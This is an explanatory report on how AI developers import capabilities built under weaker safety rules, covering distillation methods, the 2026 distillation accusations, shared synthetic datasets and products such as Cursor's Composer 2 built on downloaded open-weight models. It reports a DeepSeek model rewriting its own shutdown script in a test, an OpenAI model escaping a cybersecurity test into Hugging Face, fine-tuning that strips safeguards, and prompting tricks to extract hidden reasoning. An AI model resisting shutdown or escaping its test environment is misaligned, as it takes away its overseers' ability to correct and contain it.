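# Importing AI capabilities built under weaker safety rules

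## Safety rules, and how capabilities arrive from outside them

Governments and AI companies set safety rules for how people develop, release and use artificial intelligence. Some are laws, such as the European Union's AI Act. Others are promises a developer makes about its own work, such as not training a stronger model until the current one has passed certain tests. A law binds only the developers and sellers within its jurisdiction, and a company's promise binds only that company.

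A developer bound by strict safety rules can still acquire AI capabilities from outside them. It can train its model on the outputs of a model built elsewhere (distillation), use other data that such a model has generated (synthetic data), or download the other model and build on it. In each case, the developer gains abilities that someone else produced, perhaps under conditions that its own rules would have forbidden. Such a developer is an importer, even though the source may be a competitor in the same city. This raises the question of what the strict rules still achieve after the import.

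### What a model is and how people get hold of one

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, defines them as the settings that a model learns in training and that shape its responses. The weights start out random, so the model's first output is nonsense. During training, the model works through an enormous quantity of text, repeatedly predicting the next fragment. After each prediction, a procedure measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of fragments, the weights encode nearly everything the model can do. Developers don't write these abilities in by hand, and no one can yet reliably identify them by inspecting the weights.

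That first stage takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of money. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, usually for a small fraction of the cost. It can turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, or an assistant into a specialist in tax law, and developers also use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of recent progress to techniques that developers apply after the initial training. This helps importers, who can often afford fine-tuning even if they could never afford the initial training.

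A developer can keep a finished model's weights on its own servers and let customers send in questions through a website or a programming interface. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight and lets anyone copy, run and alter it. On its own servers, the developer can filter questions and answers, watch for abuse, close accounts and quickly tighten the safeguards. It can do none of this for a downloaded copy. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted that developers who publish weights can no longer see what users do with them or withdraw access, and that a hostile user can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning and pass the altered model on. Users also trick hosted models into giving forbidden answers, so the difference is one of degree, but NTIA judged that open-weight models have far fewer safeguards overall.

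*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a recent test by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with filters switched on. The result covers only one behaviour in one model, but the filters that lowered the rate run on the provider's side, so a company that downloads the weights has to build its own.

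Provider control also has drawbacks. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, by the journalist Peter Hall, reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model, importing a capability to get around safeguards that were hindering its defence against the attack.

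### Process rules and product rules

A process rule governs how people develop a model. A product rule governs the finished model or its use, whoever built it and wherever.

China has a recent process rule. Since March 2026, organisations there have had to put most of their AI activities before an internal ethics committee, and some high-risk activities may also need review by outside experts, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers. The EU's ban on "nudifying" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people, is a product rule. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

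Suppose a company under each rule imports a model from abroad. The Chinese ethics committee can review what its own organisation intends to do with the model, but it had no say over the training, which a foreign laboratory has already completed. A process rule has this gap for imported models because the acts it governs happened earlier and in another jurisdiction. The nudifier ban still applies, because a business that offers the tool to Europeans breaks the ban whether it trained the model itself or downloaded it.

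In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019), the philosopher Luciano Floridi illustrates the gap with a hypothetical case of what he calls ethics dumping. A company trains a face-recognition system on personal data in a country with weak privacy law. The same training would be illegal in the EU, but the company imports the finished system and deploys it there without penalty. If European law set conditions on the system itself, the system would have to meet them on arrival.

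The OpenAI episode is a good reason for lawmakers to keep process rules rather than regulate only products. The model was experimental and under test when it broke into another company's systems. Because there was no product to regulate yet, only a rule about development could have prevented the harm.

Many rules in force cover both the product and how it was developed. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to providers who offer a service to the Chinese public, and they exempt research that isn't made available to the public, so the product triggers them. But they also require providers to use lawful training data, which is part of the development process. A rule like this can cover an imported model because the importer is responsible for how it was developed, though the importer may not be able to find that out.

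### One chain, followed through

In a hypothetical case, developers A and C work in a country with two rules. The process rule requires anyone doing a very large training run to pause partway and test the model for dangerous abilities before continuing. The product rule forbids anyone to offer the public a system that gives working help with attacks on computer networks. Developer B works in a country with neither rule.

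| Step | Process rule: test before training continues | Product rule: no public system that helps attack networks |
|---|---|---|
| A trains a large model | Binds A, which pauses and tests | Nothing on offer yet |
| B trains a comparable model abroad | Does not bind B | Does not bind B |
| B publishes the weights | Does not bind B | Binds B only if the law treats a download page as an offer to the country's public |
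| C downloads B's model and fine-tunes it | Does not bind C, whose fine-tuning is far too small to count | Nothing on offer yet |
| C sells a service built on the result | No large training run, so nothing to test | Binds C exactly as it would bind A |

In the end, the country has a model of the size the process rule was meant to cover, but no one has run the test, and C has broken no law. A has spent time and money on the test and competes with a firm that has not. The product rule works better, since C must meet the same standard as A. C may find that harder than A would, because it did not train the model and knows less about what is in it.

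The product rule is also weak when a private person downloads B's model and runs it at home, because there is no seller to regulate. The law can forbid the use as well, but the authorities must then find individual users, which is much harder than inspecting a company.

The outcome changes again if the strict process rule is a promise A made rather than a law. The rule then never applied to C, which could have trained an untested model in the same country as A.

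A capability can also start with A and return to A's country through B. B sends A's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The only rule of A's that applies to B at this stage is a contractual one, in A's terms of service. B's model gains some of the abilities of A's model, and C then downloads B's model into the country where those abilities originated. A's model underwent the test, but the results describe that model with A's safeguards. C cannot rely on them for B's model, which has different weights and was trained for B's own purposes.

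The first step, from an American model to a Chinese one, has a documented counterpart. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It considers models built this way unlikely to keep the original safeguards. Anthropic competes with all three and supports American export controls, so it has an interest in the accusation, but it also gives its grounds for attribution, such as network addresses and request data that matched particular staff. The evidence for the step back to the United States is more general. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight in August 2026. This establishes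 wide use, some of it presumably by firms in C's position, but does not trace any one ability from an American model to a Chinese one and back.

### "Weaker" than which rule?

Real jurisdictions can't be ranked simply from strict to lax. In the invented chain, B's conditions were easy to call weaker because B's country had no rules. The main jurisdictions' rules, as of early December 2026, are as follows.

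The EU has the broadest statute. Its duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The bans added this year, including one on nudifying tools, took effect on 2 December. Most rules for "high-risk" systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. These dates come from a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October.

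The US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, according to *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted laws for the most powerful models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

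China has no single AI law either, but the government plans to speed one up, according to the business news outlet Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). It does have narrower measures in force. Besides the ethics reviews, The Legal 500 describes registration of services offered to the public that could sway opinion, labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and protections for users of companion chatbots since July 2026.

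Which jurisdiction has the weaker rules depends on the subject. Anyone who opens a chatbot to the Chinese public may first have to file it with the authorities, and 48 generative AI services completed that filing in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). American federal law has no equivalent, so an American model entering China comes from the country with weaker rules on registration and labelling. But California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and on that subject China may well have the weaker rules. Both countries lie outside the EU's AI Act, and a model from either may have been built in ways that the Act would not allow.

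Safety practices also differ between developers within one country. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy on when it will release weights. The policy sorts each model into one of three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek can release a model that is below the strongest existing open-weight model. One that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. In the top tier, DeepSeek will not publish weights without documented evidence of a safe margin below its red lines. It also tests candidates without the protections of its own servers, since downloaders will run them that way. The policy is only a few days old and has no track record, and its threshold for closer scrutiny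 rises if a rival publishes a stronger open model. It is still stricter than releasing weights without conditions, a difference an importer would miss by assuming that all Chinese models come from one lax regime. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares open-weight policy in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, likewise found significant disparities in safety practice between developers as well as between jurisdictions.

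Anyone who says a model was built under weaker rules therefore needs to name a rule that binds the importer and show that the model's maker did not have to follow it or anything like it.

### Putting the question so that evidence can answer it

Once someone has named the rule, the test is whether the harm it targets falls or arrives by another route. Compliance figures can't show which happened, since everyone in the hypothetical chain complied.

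The nudifier ban is a fairly clear example. The harm it targets is the number of people whose faked nude pictures circulate. If the apps disappear from European app stores but that number stays the same because people have switched to running downloaded models on their own computers, the ban has only changed how the pictures are made. If the number halves, the ban has done half its job, even though people can still use downloaded models.

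Whether imports defeat the rule that obliges A to pause and test depends on why the country adopted it. If the aim was to prevent accidents during development, the rule still lowers the risk in A's laboratory. C's import does not bring B's laboratory into the country, although C's payments may help fund B's next untested run. If the aim was to keep dangerous abilities out of public hands, B's download defeats the rule unless a product rule stops C, and product rules will rarely stop private users at home.

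Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Hall's article that once capable models are free to download, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. This is a serious argument against rules with that aim, but its strength depends on how good the free alternative is and when it appears. If an equally good model is already available, the restriction achieves little. If one appears six months later, the restriction has given defenders six months to repair software, though they may not use that time. The argument does not apply to rules against laboratory accidents, nor does it address people who support a strict rule because they want no part in the conduct it forbids, whatever happens elsewhere.

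## Learning from another model's outputs

How soon a free alternative to a restricted model appears depends partly on how quickly other developers can learn from a model whose weights they don't have. They do this mainly through distillation, which requires only the teacher model's answers. A developer can therefore gain an ability without doing the training that a process rule governs or knowing how anyone else did it.

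### The classic method

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to transfer what a large model had learned to a smaller one, and they had full access to both.

Suppose a language model has to continue the sentence "She poured the tea into the", and only three words are available: "cup", "mug" and "shoe". The teacher gives each word a raw score, called a logit. Here the logits are 4, 2 and 0. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

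probability of word i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In the formula, zᵢ is the logit of word i and T is a setting called the temperature. At temperature 1, the three exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Temperature 2 halves the logits first, and the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranking stays the same, but the less likely words now have high enough probabilities to influence the student.

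Ordinary training text has only one word in a given position, say "cup", so "mug" and "shoe" count as equally wrong. A teacher model's probabilities also show that "mug" would have been reasonable and "shoe" would not. Similarly, *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes that when a teacher assigns high probabilities to several labels for an image, the image probably lies close to the boundary between them.

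The student learns from the true word and the teacher together. Training reduces a number called the loss, which in this method is a weighted average of two parts:

loss = α · H(true word, student at temperature 1) + (1 − α) · T² · H(teacher at T, student at T)

H is cross-entropy, the sum over all words of the target probability times the negative logarithm of the student's probability. It is lowest when the student's probabilities match the target. The weight α sets how much the true word counts. As the temperature T rises, the teacher's influence on the student shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T², so the factor T² is included to keep the true word from dominating.

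Suppose the student's logits for "cup", "mug" and "shoe" are 4, 1 and 1. It correctly scores "cup" highest but gives "mug" and "shoe" the same score. At temperature 1 it gives "cup" a probability of 0.91, so the first cross-entropy is about 0.09. At temperature 2 its probabilities are 0.69, 0.15 and 0.15, compared with the teacher's 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the second cross-entropy is about 0.87. With α at 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 4 × 0.87, or roughly 1.79. Training on the true word alone would push "mug" and "shoe" down by the same amount, whereas the teacher's term pushes "mug" up and "shoe" down. Training repeats this process at every position in the text.

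Hinton and his co-authors found that giving the true answer a small weight in training helped. A small student usually can't match its teacher exactly, so it does better if its errors lean towards the correct answer.

### When only the text is visible

A company that sells access to a model through a programming interface (an API) typically returns only the model's words, not the full set of probabilities behind them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this rules out the classic method. An outsider sees only "cup" and would have to ask the same question hundreds of times and count the answers to estimate the 0.87 and the 0.12.

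Developers therefore train on whole answers. They send the teacher a large set of prompts, save the replies, discard the poor ones and fine-tune the student to predict each remaining reply one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. In the formula, the second part disappears and the teacher's word replaces the true one. Replies that include step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable because the student learns to produce the steps as well as the result. Lambert thinks Google probably began hiding the reasoning of its Gemini models because it feared distillation. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got around such hiding by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.

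*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness of training on saved answers. The student practises continuing the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own, and an early mistake can lead to situations its training didn't cover. "On-policy" methods address this by giving the student feedback on answers it writes during training. One method is to keep sending the student's answers to the teacher for scoring, which is effective but expensive. Another is to train a third model, the critic, to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's. The student writes several answers to each prompt, the critic scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The developer collects the teacher's answers once and reuses them throughout training.

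The critic can learn to recognize the teacher's answers while giving all the student's answers nearly the same score, which leaves the student little to learn from. With GPT-5 as teacher and a small Qwen model as student, Cui and colleagues found severe cases of this in about 8.5% of the groups of answers, and their correction reduced that to below 2%. Their work shows that researchers are still improving distillation from closed models using only the text those models produce.

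A developer can also use the teacher as a grader. The student attempts a task, the teacher marks the attempt against a list of criteria, and the marks serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever scores well. The student learns the teacher's standard for a good answer without copying its sentences. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude in this way. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that this helped much, because graders give messy signals, the strongest models cost too much to consult throughout such training, and there were very few samples.

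### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's February account of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges divides very unevenly among the three firms it names.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 79% | coding by AI agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | about 21% | agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
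| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% | reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It alleges that the firms bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the firms' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

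OpenAI and Google made similar complaints in the same month, and Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. In June Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). In September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese firms (2026). They named six firms, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's original three. They alleged that these firms had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy.

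The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out, so either the list or the dates must be wrong. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory for claims about any particular model, though it doesn't refute the general charge.

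Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, November 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A February 2026 paper with authors from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan describes using GPT-4o to generate plans that taught a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents.

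The published accounts of these projects leave little doubt that Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models. But the projects are tiny compared with the campaigns Anthropic describes, and they don't confirm its claims about fraudulent accounts. Reuters found that the Chinese government encourages distillation to spread AI through manufacturing, but doesn't tell companies to use American models as teachers.

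An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems. An American provider that catches this can close the account, but it cannot withdraw answers the customer has already saved, just as a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

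### The replies, and distillation as ordinary practice

The accused companies have said little in public. None of the three accused in February had issued a statement countering the claims when Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* appeared. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the September advisory.

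The Chinese government has answered at more length. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), from July, sets out the ministry's argument that the accusations lack evidence and a legal basis. The ministry says that Chinese models follow American ones so closely that copying is a poor explanation, and that many American companies have themselves distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, it called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Neither reply addresses particular accounts or dates. In private, officials were a little more accommodating. Reuters reports that at a July meeting in Chengdu they told their American counterparts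 they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

Many Americans also consider distillation normal. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face that called distillation essential for evaluating and improving models and asked policymakers to address unlawful extraction through narrower rules, according to Caixin. Some signatories have an obvious interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Hugging Face distributes the models. Lambert, who has less at stake, argues in Interconnects that any use of synthetic data from a model one doesn't own is arguably distillation. He recalls that American academics worried for years about whether their own projects broke providers' terms, and that no provider acted against the smaller projects.

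Anthropic's complaint also met some mockery. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that the company had agreed only months earlier to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries for training.

Anthropic calls distillation widely used and legitimate, so the dispute is mostly about access: false accounts, regional restrictions, and terms of service that forbid training a competitor. Courts may have trouble resolving even that dispute because neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly, as a Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin. Whether the access was honest makes no difference for a safety rule, though, because the same 16 million exchanges would have passed on the same abilities if Anthropic had sold them willingly.

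### How much 16 million exchanges amount to

Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not their length. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token training set. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, because agents' coding sessions run long, and estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, which would be 1% to 2.7% of the same training set. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 0.3 billion tokens at 2,000 each, and Lambert expects that their effect was negligible.

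For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. A single pass through 32 billion tokens would therefore also add only about 0.2% to the compute, which would make little difference under a rule that applies above a certain amount of compute.

The 15 trillion tokens are a misleading comparison for judging how much the student improves. Most of them are raw text of very mixed quality, used in the first stage of training. Developers use distilled answers mainly in fine-tuning, where datasets are far smaller. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens, so even the low estimate for the Claude exchanges exceeds it. The answers are also unusually dense in useful information, because the teacher model has already worked through the problem. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is in reusing the result of one expensive query.

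*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how Nvidia's developers tested the effect of synthetic training data. They wrote questions and answers modelled on the training portions of public test sets, added them to a late training run of 100 billion tokens and compared the results. The score on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9. General knowledge and coding scores improved by about two points each, and the mathematics score barely changed, from 87.6 to 87.9. The developers kept the actual test questions out of the data, but training on thousands of questions in the same style makes a model better at that style, so some of the GPQA gain may come from familiarity with the format.

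The pattern fits Lambert's view that distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where its model is still weak. His example is a research physics benchmark on which American models lead by a wide margin. A first batch of answers from a leading model would get a competitor started there. Another teacher model adds less in mathematics, where many models are already strong.

### What distillation has not been shown to transfer

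Nobody has shown that a student acquires all of its teacher's abilities. Reuters describes distillation as a way to preserve selected skills in a cheaper system, and says it cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for computing power. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers is an early step, followed by a long period of reinforcement learning in which the student has to generate its own attempts. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing power at that stage, and Lambert argues that another model's text can't replace them. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows.

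A weaker model can be a better teacher than a stronger one. Lambert reports that developers of open reasoning datasets have struggled to replace their existing teachers with the most powerful models, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model nobody expected. Some teachers make a student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand.

The biggest factual dispute is over how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason why they have closed in on American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The American agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude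 Fable 5, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 came too late to have had any effect. Counting exchanges can't settle the dispute, because it doesn't measure how much any model improved. So far, there is good evidence that distillation gave these firms a head start in particular skills such as coding, but weak evidence that it is the core of everything they have achieved.

The method also requires outside access to the teacher. Competitors cannot distil a dangerous ability from a model that its developer keeps in-house, but selling access to the model makes this possible, even if the developer never releases the weights. The student can also pick up unwanted traits from the teacher's answers, as a later section explains.

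### Western developers with Chinese teachers

The Chinese ministry's claim that American companies learn from Chinese models is correct in at least one documented case. In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released a model called Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of Inkling's training used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

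According to Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes*, Thinking Machines first trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then fine-tuned the model on synthetic data from Kimi and other open-weight models, and used most of the remaining compute for reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Kimi's outputs gave the later training a starting point, and Inkling went on to outscore Kimi on some tests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 63.8% on a test of command-line work, against 51.3% for Kimi K2.5, but 46.0% against Kimi's 50.2% on a broad exam that allows the use of tools.

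The same card describes the training data as public, acquired from third parties, or "synthetically generated or augmented", and does not name Kimi. A customer who read only the card would not learn that one of the teacher models was Chinese.

Inkling partly completes the loop in the hypothetical chain, in which an ability leaves A's country and returns through B. The second half, from Moonshot to an American developer, is public, but the first half still rests on the allegations by Anthropic and the agencies. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, points out the incentive behind the loop: an American developer may lawfully train on Kimi's outputs, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the equivalent use of theirs. The American companies wrote this restriction to protect their models, but it gives their domestic competitors a reason to train on a Chinese model's outputs instead.

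The evidence about Meta is weaker than in the Inkling case. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta was using Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss to train a closed model codenamed Avocado. "Using" could mean anything from copying answers to cleaning up data. *Meta Said to Shift to Profit-Driven AI Model Development Using Alibaba's Qwen* (Sun, 2025) relays the same report. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had earlier warned about censorship in Chinese models.

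### Datasets that carry the answers to third parties

Thinking Machines chose its teacher models, but other developers get a teacher model's outputs in a dataset that someone else compiled, and may never query the model themselves.

Nvidia publishes such datasets under the name Nemotron. One of them, Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, contains synthetic examples in code, mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained on this dataset, reports that Nvidia generated much of it with Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's models. The EngGPT2 model therefore learned from the outputs of two Chinese developers' models through a dataset published by an American chip company.

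The developers call EngGPT2 "sovereign", a word that governments and companies use for AI that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes another model with the same aim, trained on the same Nvidia dataset, which can be obtained without fraudulent accounts. The model's developers took about 337 billion tokens from the dataset and trained on each part three to six times, for a total of roughly 1.6 trillion tokens, or 6.7% of everything the model processed in training. Some of the examples may come from other sources, so 6.7% is an upper limit on what the Chinese models contributed through that dataset. It is still about thirty times the share in the Claude calculation above.

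If the American agencies are right about DeepSeek and Alibaba, some of what these two models learned may have come originally from Claude or GPT. The answers would have been passed on three times, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have noticed the last two transfers, because those didn't involve their servers.

Licence terms do carry over to models trained on the data. Anyone who trains a model on Nvidia's dataset and then distributes that model has to meet requirements in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, as the developers of EngGPT2 acknowledge. In December 2025 OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, began marking models whose licences allow people to train on their outputs, and it lets customers block all others automatically (Goyal, 2025, *Distillable Models and Synthetic Data Pipelines with NeMo Data Designer*). A developer who uses this filter has permission to learn from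 the teacher but still doesn't know which tests the teacher's developer ran, or which models the teacher learned from.

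## Building products on downloaded open-weight models

A company that downloads a model's weights gets all of the model's abilities at once, while a developer that trains on its answers gets only some of them. The company can then sell those abilities to customers who don't know where they came from. In the hypothetical chain, developer C did this with B's model. In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, did much the same with a model from Moonshot.

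### From the download page to the product

Developers usually publish open weights on Hugging Face or a similar platform. Alongside the weights they post a licence, a configuration file that describes the model's internal layout, and often a model card, which explains how they built and tested the model. A company that downloads the model knows only what the developer chose to publish about its origin.

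The company then runs the model on its own servers or on servers rented from a hosting firm. Most companies also adapt the model by fine-tuning, merging or compression. Merging combines models that share a layout, most simply by averaging their weights. If a weight is 0.8 in one model and 0.2 in the other, an equal merge sets it to 0.5. Compression often means storing each weight less precisely. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about half a terabyte at 4 bits.

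All three defeat the simplest check on origin, which is to compare file hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing even one weight produces a different one.

| Step | What remains of the origin | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Name, licence, model card, exact files | The developer rarely learns who uses the model, or for what |
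| Hosting | Usually the original name, in the host's internal records | Users of the service see no sign of it |
| Fine-tuning | Usually the layout and vocabulary, and a resemblance between old and new weights | The matching hash; the original test results no longer describe the model |
| Merging | Some resemblance to each parent model | A clear record of which parent a behaviour came from |
| Compression | Approximately the same weights | The matching hash |
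| Renaming | The company's own records | The name, for everyone outside the company |
| Sale inside another service | The model's answers, and sometimes clues in network traffic | Outsiders' access to the weights |

The company that adapts the model normally knows where it came from. Its customers don't get that information unless the company passes it on, and a second company that builds on the product may never get it. *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, warns that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin.

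### How Cursor's base model became known

When Cursor launched Composer 2, it presented the model as evidence of its own research and did not mention Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer called Fynn discovered within hours that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed each outgoing request. One request contained the model's internal identifier, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl", short for Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning.

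Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the company should have disclosed it from the start. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery, but the House report also attributes it to an independent developer. Cursor had exposed the clue by accident. Its previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

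Cursor had previously avoided saying whether the first Composer was a fine-tuned open model. When the company released it in October 2025, someone asked one of its researchers directly, and the researcher replied that the team's focus was on reinforcement learning (Willison, 2025).

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains the choice. The team compared candidates on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming, how well they tracked state, and how efficiently they would run. It then trained the model further on a large dataset of mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on software tasks that resembled real Cursor sessions.

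Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said publicly that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. If that's right, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. In the hypothetical chain, C's fine-tuning was too small for the process rule to count, but a company that trains on this scale might cross a compute threshold by itself. Robinson's figure doesn't show how much of Composer 2's ability came from each company, though, and Cursor had an obvious interest in stressing its own share.

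Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, an American hosting firm. Kimi's licence permits commercial use, but according to the agency Digital Applied (2026) it requires attribution from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The agency thinks Cursor had almost certainly passed the threshold by late 2025. Moonshot did not mention attribution in its statement, so it is unclear whether the partnership had changed that requirement.

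### Airbnb and DoorDash

The House report examines Anysphere, Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash. The committees began questioning the first two in April and DoorDash in July, and all three supplied documents and briefed staff.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of the report. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day.

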